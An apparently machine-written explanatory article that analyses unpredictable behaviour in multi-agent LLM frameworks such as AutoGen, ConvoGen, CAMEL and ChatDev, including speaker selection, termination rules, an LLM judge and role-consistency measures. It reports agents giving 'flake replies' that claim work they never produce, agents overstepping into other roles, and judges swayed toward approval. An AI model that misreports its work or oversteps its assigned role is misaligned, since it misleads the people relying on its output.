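# Unpredictable behaviour in multi-agent LLM frameworks such as AutoGen, and its control by prompt tuning and filtering

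## How agents converse in AutoGen and where surprises enter

AutoGen is an open-source framework for building programs in which several language models work on a task by sending one another messages. Microsoft Research and university collaborators released it in 2023, and it was one of the earliest frameworks of its kind. Developers use such systems to answer questions, write code and produce artificial dialogues for training or testing other models. The agents sometimes ramble, take over one another's roles, loop, stop before the work is done, or do things nobody requested. ConvoGen, a 2025 Microsoft paper on synthetic conversations, says that prompt tuning and conversation filtering can mitigate this unpredictability. Whether that is right depends on where the behaviour comes from, and most of its sources are present in a single AutoGen conversation.

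An agent here is a language model with a role assigned by a prompt. It can send and receive messages, and sometimes it can use tools such as a search function. Its system message contains the standing instructions that set its role and rules, and typically opens with a line such as "You are a data analyst." Two agents in the same program often run on the same underlying model and differ only in their system messages and tools. An orchestration framework is the software that carries messages between agents, decides which one acts next and decides when to stop.

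*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes two ready-made agents. The assistant agent writes answers or code. The user proxy stands in for the person and can pass on what a human types, or run the assistant's code and send back the result. When only these two take part, they don't need a manager, because each replies automatically to whatever it receives until a termination condition (the rule that ends the conversation) is met. With more agents, developers can use a group chat, in which a manager repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects the reply and sends it to all the others.

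Developers steer AutoGen conversations with plain-English instructions, such as system messages, and with Python code. The code is more predictable. A line that caps a conversation at 25 messages works every time, while an instruction asking an agent to be brief works most or some of the time, depending on the model and the rest of its context.

### One group chat, step by step

Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a tutorial for AutoGen's later versions, follows three agents as they work out which Miami Heat player scored the most points in 2006–07 and by what percentage his total rebounds changed from 2007–08 to 2008–09. A planning agent divides and delegates the work, a web search agent has a search tool, and a data analyst has a tool that computes percentage changes. All three run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The tutorial prints the run's trace, a full record of its messages and actions,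 which ends with the answer 85.98%.

In a typical group chat, a user proxy posts the opening message, though in the tutorial the program posts it directly under the label "user". Little can go wrong at this step apart from a badly worded question or leftover messages from an earlier task. AutoGen keeps the conversation after a task ends, so unless the developer resets the team, the next question is added to everything the agents wrote about the last one.

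The manager then picks a speaker. AG2, a separately maintained fork of AutoGen, documents the options in the original design: fixed rotation, random choice, choice by a human, a function the developer writes, or choice by a language model, which is the default. The default prompt places the model "in a role play game", lists the available roles, includes the conversation and asks for only the name of the next role. Wu and colleagues chose this role-play wording after a small pilot study. Sometimes the model returns no name, or several. The software then asks again, up to twice by default, and if it still has no single name, it gives the turn to the next agent in the list. An agent can therefore speak even though neither the developer nor the model chose it. The software prints these exchanges only if the developer turns that on, so the cause is easy to miss.

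Fixed rotation avoids the problem but gives turns to agents that have nothing to add. Microsoft recommends that developers keep the selection prompt short, especially for small models, and consider moving the choice of agent into code once they find themselves writing several conditions for each agent.

The chosen agent then replies, which introduces randomness directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same agent given the same messages can therefore write something different next time. Small differences in wording can have large effects. For example, the tutorial's search tool, a stand-in with canned answers, returns the 2006–07 scores only if the query contains the exact characters "2006-2007". The agent's query contained them in the printed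 run, but a query for "2006/07" would have returned "No data found" and the conversation would have continued differently.

The system message limits an agent's replies but does not fully determine them. The web search agent's instructions include the sentence "You make only one search call at a time." In the first printed run, the agent makes three searches, one after another. Microsoft then adds a function that hands the turn back to the planner after each message from another agent, and runs the same question again. This time the search agent sends two searches at once, breaking one of the four sentences in its unchanged instructions, plausibly because the planner had just listed both rebound searches together with the player's name filled in. This did no harm and may have saved time. If the agent had put both seasons into a single query, the tool would have returned only the earlier season's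 figure.

The reply then goes to all the other agents, so the shared context grows with every turn. In the printed run, a job of three searches and one calculation, the planner's first call to the model had 161 input tokens and its last had 528. Each message becomes part of the input to every later reply and to the manager's choice of speaker, so a chance remark on the second turn can still affect the tenth.

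Errors travel by the same route. Suppose the search tool had returned 241 rebounds for 2007–08 where the stored figure is 214. The analyst would have correctly calculated a rise of 65.1% from the wrong number, and the planner would probably have reported it as the answer. None of the three system messages includes an instruction to check another agent's figures. One countermeasure is to label what is certain and what is not. In a talk that accompanies the paper by Wu and colleagues, Adam Fourney of Microsoft Research described a team of agents that keeps a ledger with separate entries for verified facts, facts still to look up or work out, and educated guesses. He said the guesses give the models room to speculate without "some of the downstream negative effects of hallucination" (plausible but false output).

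Finally, the software checks the termination condition. The tutorial combines two conditions, which stop the run when a message contains the word "TERMINATE" or after 25 messages. The planner's system message includes an instruction to end its summary with that word, but the reply is sampled, so the planner may leave the word out. The agents would then keep taking turns until they reached the 25-message limit. The run could also end too early, because the condition accepts the word from any agent. For example, a search agent that wrote "the planner can now say TERMINATE" would end the run immediately.

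Other keyword rules have the same weakness. In a Microsoft code sample for AutoGen's successor, a conversation between a copywriter agent and a reviewer agent ends as soon as the reviewer's message contains "approve". It would also end if the reviewer wrote "I cannot approve this" or "I disapprove".

A cap on the number of turns is more dependable, but it can stop the agents before the work is done or let them continue afterwards. The original group chat stops after ten rounds by default, whether or not the agents have finished. In a Microsoft sample, a copywriter and a reviewer alternate for up to five turns. The reviewer approves the slogan on the fourth, and the fifth message contains only thanks and the slogan again. Having no cap is worse. In the current version of AG2, a free-form channel between two agents never closes by itself because each agent answers every message it gets, so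 the developer has to count the messages and close the channel.

### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

These details apply to particular versions of the software, and there have been several. Chi Wang, a co-author of the AutoGen paper, says the team first built AutoGen inside FLAML, an older open-source project, and moved it to its own repository in October 2023. The first public preview came out in September 2023, according to AG2, a fork that split from the codebase in November 2024. Wang and Qingyun Wu, the paper's first author, administer the fork.

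In January 2025 Microsoft released version 0.4 of AutoGen, which the company's *AutoGen v0.4* calls "a complete redesign". Users had struggled with the old architecture and its limited tools for debugging and intervening. Two classes replaced the old group chat, one that rotates speakers in a fixed order and one that uses a model to select the next speaker. Microsoft says they cover all of the old group chat's capabilities. By default, though, the original lets an agent speak twice in a row, while the new selector avoids this unless the developer allows it or no other agent is available. The same agents with the same prompts can therefore hold a different conversation after an upgrade, and results from 2023 or 2024 experiments may not carry over exactly.

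In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Framework, which merges ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another of its toolkits. AutoGen went into maintenance mode. VentureBeat quoted Microsoft as saying that AutoGen would get no new features but would still receive bug fixes and security patches. A notice on the front page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository has since described the project as "community managed going forward", which sounds like a smaller commitment. Agent Framework reached version 1.0 on April 3, 2026.

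Group chat survived the move, although accounts differ on this. Microsoft (2026) lists it among the stable patterns in the version 1.0 announcement, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), from July, reports that it is now stable in both Python and .NET. It works much as it did before. An orchestrator picks the speaker by rotation, by a function or by asking an agent, and then sends the reply to all the others. The disagreement probably comes from Microsoft's migration guide, which still lists model-driven speaker selection under "Future Patterns" and converts AutoGen's rotating group chat into a plain sequence of agents.

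Version 1.0 of AG2, the AutoGen fork, replaces group chat with a "Network" of channels, each with its own rules about who may speak. The original group chat class remains in a separate package, AG2 Classic, which gets only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*.

### How small errors add up

A long conversation needs many steps to go right. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is about 67%. With 50 steps, it falls to 36%. For 95% of 20-step runs to be free of errors, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

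Errors in real conversations are not independent, because agents read what other agents have written. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text world, Wu and colleagues saw their agents sometimes repeat the same mistake until they were stuck in a loop. Errors of that sort cluster within runs, which can greatly change the share of runs that are clean. Suppose the planner misreads the task in one run out of fifty, every step of that run goes wrong, and the other forty-nine runs are flawless. Then 98% of steps succeed and 98% of runs are clean. At the other extreme, if no two errors ever fell in the same 20-step run, they would spoil 20 times 2%, or 40%, of the runs and leave 60% clean. A success rate of 98% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 60% to 98% of runs being clean, and finding where a system lies in that range requires whole traces.

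The assumption that errors go unrepaired is also wrong. AutoGen's default assistant has instructions to correct its code when the result contains an error. In ALFWorld, Wu and colleagues added a third agent that supplies commonsense reminders when errors start to recur. In their chess program, a board agent rejects illegal moves, and the player agent then proposes another. If the 20-step task had a check that caught nine errors in ten and allowed one retry, with the same 98% chance of success, each step would succeed 99.76% of the time and about 95% of runs would finish with no unrepaired errors.

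The nine-in-ten figure is invented for the calculation. Checks at least that good exist for chess moves and for code that crashes, but they are much harder to find for a figure that an agent found on the web, or for whether a simulated customer talks like a real one. The 67% is best read as a warning about long chains of steps, not as an estimate for any actual system.

### Random variation and systematic faults

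When a developer reruns the same task, some mistakes disappear and others take their place. This random variation comes mostly from sampling. Other faults are systematic and recur in every run because something in the set-up produces them. For example, with 241 stored in the search tool, every run that used the figure correctly would arrive at 65.1%. The tutorial's search agent also has a system message that calls its tool "search_tool", although the tool's actual name is "search_web_tool". This mismatch is present in every run, but the agent used the right name in the printed ones.

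The boundary is not always clear. The rule that looks for "approve" is a permanent defect in the code, but it causes failures only when the reviewer happens to write the wrong phrase, so the failures look random to an observer.

A developer cannot tell from one trace whether a fault is random or systematic, but several runs of the same task can give a rough indication. Retrying, or taking the majority answer from several runs, helps against random errors. It does not help against a systematic fault and can make matters worse, since five runs that wrongly agree on 65.1% look more convincing than one. Making the model's sampling less random reduces variation in its replies but does not remove a systematic fault.

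### Prompt tuning and conversation filtering

ConvoGen's two remedies are prompt tuning, which happens before a conversation, and filtering, which happens after it. In work on agents, prompt tuning means rewriting the agents' instructions, by hand or with a program that searches for better wordings. These instructions include the system messages, as well as the short agent descriptions and the manager's selection prompt, which influence who speaks.

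Machine-learning researchers also use "prompt tuning" to mean a different technique, which AutoGen does not depend on. They leave the model unchanged and train a short series of numerical vectors, called a "soft prompt", which the software places in front of the model's input. Nobody can read a soft prompt as English, and training one normally requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chat model do not have.

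Rewriting a prompt is also different from changing the program, although developers often do both together. For the search agent that sent two searches at once, a developer could state the rule more firmly in the system message, which might make the agent break it less often. AutoGen also has a setting that turns off simultaneous tool calls, which does not depend on the model following an instruction. Microsoft tells developers to use this setting when one agent calls others as tools. When an experiment changes both wording and code and the results improve, it is hard to know how much the wording contributed.

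Conversation filtering comes afterwards. It means discarding or repairing generated conversations that fail a check, before anybody uses them as data. The check can be a simple programmed rule such as a length limit, a human reader, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or labels the output of other models. (The safety filters that Agent Framework can apply to messages while agents are still running are a different thing.)

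Filtering is far better suited to producing training dialogues than to answering a user's question. A person waiting for the answer about rebounds gains little when the software discards a failed conversation, except that it may prompt another attempt. When the goal is training data, discarded dialogues can be replaced with new ones. If 67% of conversations were clean and the filter recognised every bad one, 1,000 good dialogues would require about 1,500 attempts, and the only loss would be computing time.

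Much depends on whether the filter recognises bad conversations. In the earlier example where the search tool returns 241, the turns are short, every agent keeps to its role, and the planner closes with the right keyword. A filter that looked for rambling, role-swapping or a missing ending would keep this conversation, even though the task failed and a model trained on it would be learning from a false figure.

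## ConvoGen: overlong turns and a 30-token limit

The agents in *ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025) play invented people who chat with one another, and their conversation is the product. The three researchers, all at Microsoft AI, propose using such dialogues to train and test conversational models, and to enlarge existing datasets for tasks such as summarising conversations. They wanted a cheaper source of dialogue than paying people to write it, especially for conversations with more than two speakers. Existing datasets of that kind mostly come from television scripts, films or recorded speech.

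### From personas to a group chat

ConvoGen works in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes an "experience", which is a cast of characters plus a reason for them to talk. Each character gets a name, a job, hobbies, a way of speaking, some memories, and qualities such as a sense of humour. GPT-4o then describes how the characters know one another and what situation brings them together, and writes a topic and an opening line. In some experiments, GPT-4o starts with ready-made characters from either the large Billion Personas collection or PERSONA-CHAT, a dataset in which crowd workers chatted while playing assigned characters.

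In the second stage, the program writes each character into the system message of an AutoGen agent, together with guidelines on how to converse. A user proxy opens a group chat with the situation, the relations, the topic and the opening line. A model picks each speaker, and the chat ends when it reaches a maximum number of turns.

The first stage uses iterative sampling, a technique the researchers devised. GPT-4o's prompt contains one example of an experience. If that example never changes, the model tends to produce hundreds of variations on it, and the conversations end up too similar. With iterative sampling, the program adds each new experience to a pool and draws later examples from that pool. GPT-4o writes eight experiences per round from the same example, so a set of 500 conversations takes about 63 rounds, and the prompts can use up to 63 different examples. A possible drawback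 is that an odd experience drawn from the pool can influence the next eight.

Gody and colleagues generated ten datasets this way, two for each source of characters, one with a fixed example and one with iterative sampling. The two that reuse the PERSONA-CHAT characters contain about 960 conversations each, and the other eight contain about 500 each.

### What the 30-token instruction changed

The agents' turns in the first four datasets were far too long, averaging between 54 and 96 words, compared with 12 to 14 in three datasets of human conversation. The researchers added an instruction to the agents' prompt to keep each response within 30 tokens. They then generated four more datasets from the same sources of characters, and the average fell to about 22 words.

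| Dataset | Words per turn | Turns per conversation | Words per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyDialog (human) | 13.6 | 7.9 | 115 |
| EmpatheticDialogues (human) | 13.7 | 4.3 | 63 |
| PERSONA-CHAT (human) | 11.8 | 15.5 | 198 |
| **No limit** | | | |
| Invented characters, fixed example | 53.9 | 6.4 | 349 |
| Invented characters, iterative sampling | 65.7 | 6.4 | 423 |
| Billion Personas, fixed example | 90.7 | 6.3 | 573 |
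| Billion Personas, iterative sampling | 96.2 | 6.2 | 601 |
| **30-token limit** | | | |
| Invented characters, fixed example | 22.6 | 9.7 | 229 |
| Invented characters, iterative sampling | 22.6 | 9.9 | 232 |
| Billion Personas, fixed example | 22.0 | 9.3 | 214 |
| Billion Personas, iterative sampling | 21.7 | 9.6 | 217 |
| PERSONA-CHAT characters, fixed example | 20.4 | 8.8 | 190 |
| PERSONA-CHAT characters, iterative sampling | 19.9 | 7.3 | 153 |

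The effect is large and consistent, and Gody and colleagues call the guideline "very important" for natural conversation. Putting the limit in the prompt was probably better here than enforcing it in software, because it lets the model write a short, complete sentence. A hard ceiling on output tokens stops any response that reaches it, even mid-sentence.

By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens of English are about 75 words, so 30 tokens are about 22 or 23 words. The agents' 22 words were therefore almost exactly as much as the instruction allowed. Before the change, agents with characters from Billion Personas wrote about 50% more than agents with invented characters. Afterwards, the four datasets were within one word of one another, so the maximum had in effect become the usual length for both kinds of character.

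In conversation, people mix long turns with short remarks like "Really?" and "Me too", and averages so close to the limit leave little room for these. If one turn in ten were only three words long, the rest would have to average more than 24 words, which is over the limit. The paper gives only averages, so the actual spread of turn lengths is unknown, but GPT-4o has produced few short turns elsewhere. When it played customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 15.3% for humans.

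The PERSONA-CHAT characters allow a closer comparison, because the agents played the same pairs of characters as the crowd workers. With a fixed example and the 30-token limit, the agents averaged 20.4 words per turn and the humans 11.8, and the humans took nearly twice as many turns. The human baselines are somewhat artificial, since DailyDialog comes from websites for learners of English and the other two datasets come from paid participants following instructions. However, turn lengths are close across all three datasets.

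Newer models still write more than people do. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the median message from simulated customers was 111 words long, compared with 19 for real customers of the same service. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares several simulators, including one built to imitate users, by how many words they need to convey each part of a request. Humans needed 34, which was 40% fewer than any of the simulators. Both papers concern people asking an assistant for help, which is a different setting from friends chatting.

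The average number of turns per conversation also rose, from about 6.3 to 9.6, but this is harder to interpret because the extra turns could come from a changed setting as easily as from the new instruction. Neither average is a whole number, as it would be if every chat ended at the same fixed cap, so perhaps the cap varied or the researchers left some messages out of the count. The full distribution of turn counts would help show the effect of any cap. In *Screen Before You Serve*, for example, a quarter of the simulated conversations had exactly eight user turns, the maximum, so the cap clearly had an effect.

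### Vocabulary, and similarity between conversations

Gody and colleagues also measured how varied the language was, using the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD). MTLD is roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. A program reads through the text and tracks the number of different words as a share of all the words so far. The share starts at 100% and drops whenever a word recurs. When it falls to 72% or below, the program closes that segment and starts a new count at the next word. The score is the average length of the segments. In "the cat saw the dog and the bird", the first segment ends at the third "the", because only five of the first seven words (71%) are different.

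| Characters | 30-token limit | MTLD, fixed example | MTLD, iterative sampling | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented | No | 107.24 | 111.47 | +4.23 |
| Billion Personas | No | 125.16 | 129.11 | +3.95 |
| Invented | Yes | 86.87 | 85.95 | −0.92 |
| Billion Personas | Yes | 98.53 | 101.76 | +3.23 |
| PERSONA-CHAT | Yes | 80.11 | 84.38 | +4.27 |

The human datasets score 49.58 (PERSONA-CHAT), 53.44 (DailyDialog) and 63.47 (EmpatheticDialogues). The EmpatheticDialogues score matches the average number of words in one of its conversations to two decimal places, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

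Without the limit, the agents' MTLD scores ranged from 107 to 129, which Gody and colleagues compare to academic prose. With it, scores for the same sources of characters ranged from 86 to 102. Using simple averages across the datasets, the limit removed about 86% of the gap between agents and humans in words per turn, but only about 40% of the gap in MTLD. The agents still used a much wider vocabulary than people do in casual talk.

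The researchers regard this fall as an improvement, which is reasonable, since casual conversation is repetitive. But they also list higher diversity than human conversation among the paper's results, and count a rise in MTLD as a success for iterative sampling. A fall and a rise can both be improvements only if there is a target value. If the target is the human score, iterative sampling moved four of the five pairs slightly further from it.

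The changes are small in any case. Gody and colleagues draw their conclusion from the PERSONA-CHAT pair, in which the sampling method was the only intended difference. The rise of 4.27 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation between conversations. With more than 950 conversations on each side, it is unlikely to be due to chance if the conversations are independent. Conversations generated in batches of eight from one example may not be. By the same calculation, the fall of 0.92 among the invented characters is too small to distinguish from no change. The PERSONA-CHAT conversations also became 19% shorter under iterative sampling, for no stated reason. At 153 words, the average conversation is less than two MTLD segments long, so each score is based on very little text.

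A bigger problem is that MTLD does not measure repetition across conversations, which iterative sampling was supposed to fix. The program scores each conversation separately and then averages the scores. If ConvoGen produced one conversation with a varied vocabulary and 499 exact copies of it, the average MTLD would be as high as for the original alone. The standard deviation would fall to zero, which might reveal the copying, but 500 near-copies with different names and hobbies would be harder to spot.

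Pooling the text would not help much either. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) calculates MTLD on all the users' messages as a single corpus, but the count still restarts after each segment, so a phrase repeated 200 words later usually doesn't affect the score.

Suitable measures existed. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends a combination that includes the compression ratio and Self-BLEU. The compression ratio measures how much a collection of texts shrinks when compressed, and texts that repeat one another more shrink more. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) applies both to random samples of 1,000 machine-written stories, comparing every pair of stories in a sample for Self-BLEU. ConvoGen's datasets are no larger than that, so the same test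 would have taken little computation. The MTLD results alone do not show whether iterative sampling made the conversations less alike.

### The GPT-4o mini judge

Gody and colleagues used an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini (a smaller relative of GPT-4o), to assess the content of the conversations. It scored how well each conversation was "grounded" in its experience, meaning how closely it fitted the characters and situation given to the agents. The judge scored nine aspects for invented characters (topic, situation, qualities, speech style, age, lifestyle, memories, relations and the experience overall) and four for ready-made characters.

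The judge did not simply pick a number from 1 to 5. The researchers read off the probability that it gave to each of the five and took the weighted average. A judge that gave 5 a probability of 90% and 4 a probability of 10% would therefore produce a score of 4.9. (The paper's description has log probabilities as the weights, presumably a slip, since these are never positive and would give negative scores.)

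The averages for the ten datasets range from 4.75 to 4.90. Memories scored lowest, between 4.17 and 4.38, so the conversations reflected the characters' pasts less reliably than the topic. The researchers conclude that the conversations are well grounded and that this validates the framework.

The scores are probably too high because of how the researchers worded the questions. For each aspect, the judge first had to explain why the conversation was grounded in it, then give a score with that explanation in view. The first question assumes that the conversation was grounded in the aspect, so a judge that complies writes several sentences in favour of a high score and none against it. Gody and colleagues added this step to give the judge more context. Asking for reasons before a score is sensible, but the request should have been neutral.

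Other experiments suggest the wording matters. *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine language models with questions that have a right or wrong answer built into them, and describes models as reasoning from the false premise. Even models with good average accuracy almost never answered every version of a question correctly. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites earlier findings that step-by-step reasoning strengthens a model's early commitments rather than correcting them. ConvoGen's procedure resembles step-by-step reasoning in that the explanation comes first.

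Some evidence also suggests that judges are easier to push towards approval than towards rejection. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) put a few worked examples in the prompt of a judge that assessed answers about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 20 or 30 percentage points, depending on the dataset. When most were rejections, the rate did not fall by a comparable amount. This is a looser parallel because Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi varied the examples and not the question.

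None of this shows how much the leading question raised ConvoGen's scores. As a simple control, the researchers could have shown the judge conversations paired with the experiences behind other conversations, and asked the same two questions. A useful judge would have given most of these mismatched pairs very low marks. The researchers could also have asked people to score a sample. They chose their scoring method, adapted from the earlier G-Eval, to match human ratings closely, but they report no human ratings for comparison.

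The judge also scored the overlong conversations about the same as the shortened ones. Datasets without the limit averaged 4.81 to 4.90, and the four corresponding datasets with it averaged 4.77 to 4.85. None of the questions was about length or naturalness, and a character can ramble while staying in character, so these scores could not have revealed the one fault that the researchers noticed and repaired.

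Counting words was a better test for ConvoGen's overlong turns than a general question about quality, which might not have revealed them either. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an LLM judge gave simulated users an average of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because the simulated users wrote more and asked more follow-up questions. The scores were nearly equal on contextual awareness and clarity, the two aspects least affected by length.

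### The claim about prompt tuning and filtering

In their conclusion, Gody and colleagues acknowledge that agents can behave unpredictably and write that this "can be mitigated through prompt tuning and conversation filtering". Their evidence for prompt tuning is the 30-token instruction, which reduced overlong turns. That fault was systematic, since turns were too long on average in all four datasets without the limit, and a single sentence in every agent's prompt is well suited to fixing a systematic fault. The paper has no counts of agents that looped, dropped their characters or wandered off the topic, either before or after the change, and word counts can't show whether better prompts would make those problems less common.

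Gody and colleagues describe no filter and give no discard rate, so the paper provides no evidence about filtering. Something may have removed a few conversations, since one of the PERSONA-CHAT datasets has 957 and the original test set has 967. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and failed calls to the model could account for it as well as a filter could. The accompanying code might include a check, but the paper would still not show how many bad conversations it caught or how many good ones it discarded.

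The judge's scores would have been the obvious basis for a filter. On the question about the overall experience, both shortened datasets with invented characters averaged 5.00. For an average over about 500 conversations to round to 5.00, the scores can have fallen short of the maximum by at most 2.5 points in total. A filter that rejected every conversation with an overall score below 4 would therefore have removed at most two from either dataset. Either almost every conversation was well grounded, or the judge failed to detect those that were not. A filter based on the memory scores could have rejected more conversations.

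Gody and colleagues also did not train or test a model on the conversations, although that is what the data is for. Turns too long for natural chat might badly harm a model learning to make small talk but not one learning to summarise. Training one model on the original conversations and another on the shortened ones, then testing both on human dialogue, would have shown how much the 30-token limit helped.

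## CAMEL and ChatDev: agents that take over each other's roles

An agent that starts doing its partner's job is harder to notice than an overlong turn, which can be found by counting words. Li, Hammoud and colleagues described this problem in *CAMEL* (2023), a system that, like ConvoGen, produces conversations as training data.

A CAMEL conversation has two main agents, both running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The "AI user" gives instructions and the "AI assistant" carries them out. In the paper's main example, a person supplies the idea of a stock-trading bot and assigns the AI user the role of stock trader and the AI assistant the role of Python programmer. Another agent turns the idea into a specific task, and the two then alternate until the AI user marks the task as done. For the AI Society dataset, a model generated 50 user roles, 50 assistant roles and 10 tasks for each pairing, giving 25,000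 conversations.

Li and colleagues describe four recurring faults. In one, role flipping, the user and assistant agents swap roles, usually because the assistant starts giving instructions. In one conversation, the user agent offered access to a folder of translated documents, and the assistant told it to hand over the first one. The user agent then offered to help with grammar and punctuation, which was the assistant's job.

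An assistant can also repeat an instruction without carrying it out. One asked to design an exercise for actors announced the exercise and then copied out the request. In a "flake reply", the assistant promises to do the task but doesn't do it. For example, one told to write a script answered only that it would write it. Finally, the agents can get stuck in an endless loop of thanks or farewells. In the published example, the assistant remarks after many goodbyes that they seem to be in a loop and asks if it can help with anything else, and then the goodbyes resume.

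### The inception prompt

The remedy was mostly to tune the prompts by hand. Both agents receive a long system message before they start, and then prompt each other without human input. Li and colleagues call this message an inception prompt and explain most of its clauses.

| Clause | Given to | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Never forget you are a" programmer "and I am a" trader | Both | Tells each agent both roles |
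| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Prevents role flipping |
| Give instructions only in a fixed format, with or without an input | User | Produces instruction–solution pairs suitable for training |
| Start with "Solution:" and be specific | Assistant | Prevents flake replies and departures from the format |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the conversation moving |
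| Decline honestly if unable to do something | Assistant | Prevents harmful or false answers |
| Keep instructing until the task is done, then reply only with a set end marker | User | Prevents loops of thanks and farewells |

None of these explanations covers repeated instructions, though requiring a specific solution may help prevent them, since a copy of the request isn't a solution. For a companion dataset about programming, Li and colleagues added blunter rules that forbid the assistant to give flake replies or ask questions.

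The program also ends a conversation when the user writes the end marker or gives no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant gives an instruction, when either agent reaches the model's token limit, or after 40 messages. These rules limit how much of a faulty conversation gets into the data. For example, a loop of farewells contains no instructions, so it should end after three rounds.

### How many faults remained

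Li and colleagues write that the clause against role flipping "prevents" it, but they don't report how often any of the four faults occurred, with or without the prompt. CAMEL-AI's *Develop Trading Bot with Role Playing*, a tutorial for the current software, contains the same clauses and says that agents "overcome" all four faults, but it gives no figures either.

Li and colleagues did measure the quality of the solutions. On 100 AI Society tasks, people preferred CAMEL's solution to a single reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of 453 votes, and preferred the single reply in 10.4%. However, GPT-4 had first written up each CAMEL conversation as a finished solution, which would have removed any loops and farewells. Because GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, it may also have improved the text. The votes are evidence that the conversations contained useful material, but not that they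 were orderly.

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, later searched the AI Society data for role flips. They counted a flip whenever a user's message contained the label "Solution:" or an assistant's message contained "Instruction:", unless the message contained both. They found flips in 2.94% of conversations. These conversations averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall.

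Only the user flipped roles. Das and colleagues suspect that confusing replies from the assistant caused this, but the termination rules may also explain it. The program stops as soon as the assistant gives an instruction, whereas the user can go without giving one for up to three rounds.

About 26% of conversations contained an "interruption", a message with neither label, such as an apology or empty praise. Of the conversations with an interruption, 8.2% also had a flip. The published figures imply a rate of about 1.1% in the other conversations. Interruptions may therefore trigger flips, although a longer conversation also gives both more chances to occur.

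The labels are only a rough guide to what went wrong. In one conversation, an accountant tells an actor to retrieve three months of bank statements. The actor replies "Solution: I will retrieve the bank statements" and ends with "Next request", but never produces them. The agent had instructions to decline whatever it couldn't do, but it gave a flake reply in the correct format, which the label search would not flag.

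In another conversation, a social media manager (the user) repeats a zoologist's list of guest speakers word for word under the label "Solution:", which counts as a flip. The zoologist still goes on to the next part of the task, and the two finish their plan with no obvious harm.

Nobody ran the same tasks with a plainer prompt, so the 2.94% doesn't show how much the inception prompt helped. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) did compare prompts, using later models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Its agents played customers and sellers with different interests. An agent "echoes" when it abandons its own identity and takes on its partner's, as when a hotel customer starts proposing packages to the hotel.

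The prompts ranged from one that only assigned the role to one adding that the customer was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or success. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations whichever prompt it received, and the OpenAI models responded inconsistently. Requiring agents to state their role in a separate field of every reply worked better, reducing echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested.

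Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a completed deal, about 93% of the total. Every case of echoing they counted was therefore a success by the usual measure, even if the customer got poor terms.

### Overstepping in ChatDev

ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated software company in which agents play executives, programmers, reviewers and testers. It divides software development into small tasks, each discussed by one agent that instructs and one that assists. It uses CAMEL's inception prompting to deal with the same faults, but adds a deliberate "role reversal", in which the assistant asks for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. CAMEL's programming prompt forbids such questions, so whether they count as a fault depends partly on the system's design.

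In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how often ChatDev agents overstep by doing work that belongs to another role. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the overstepping was between the chief executive (CEO) and the chief product officer (CPO), who settle the requirements at the start, so the researchers retrained only those two agents.

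A conversation counts as overstepping if an agent crosses its role's boundary at least once in ten turns. Zhou and colleagues treat a decision correctly marked with the word INFO in angle brackets, which ends the discussion, as a sign that neither agent overstepped. Their measure therefore depends on formatting as well as on whether the agents keep to their roles. Before retraining, Qwen's overstepping rate was 46.4% under the strict formatting rule and 67.0% under a looser one that also recognised INFO without the brackets. A looser rule would normally produce fewer violations, so it is unclear what either figure measures.

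### How the role clarity score works

Zhou and colleagues also devised a score that doesn't depend on the marker. The language model converts each role description, and everything each agent wrote, into vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Comparing each agent's vector with that of every role description gives a matrix with one row per agent.

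A softmax then turns each row into positive shares that add up to 1. It divides each similarity by a constant called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides by the total for the row. A low temperature exaggerates small differences.

If every agent's behaviour matched only its own role, the result would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues measure the distance *d* from this ideal by subtracting the identity matrix from the actual result, squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The role clarity score is 1/(1 + *d*).

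Here is an invented example with a temperature of 0.1:

| | Similarity to CEO role | Similarity to CPO role | CEO share | CPO share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEO's behaviour | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CPO's behaviour | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The CEO's row differs from the ideal by 0.12 in each column and the CPO's by 0.50. The distance is therefore √(0.12² + 0.12² + 0.50² + 0.50²), or about 0.73, and the score is 0.58. If the CPO kept to its role as well as the CEO does, the score would be 0.81.

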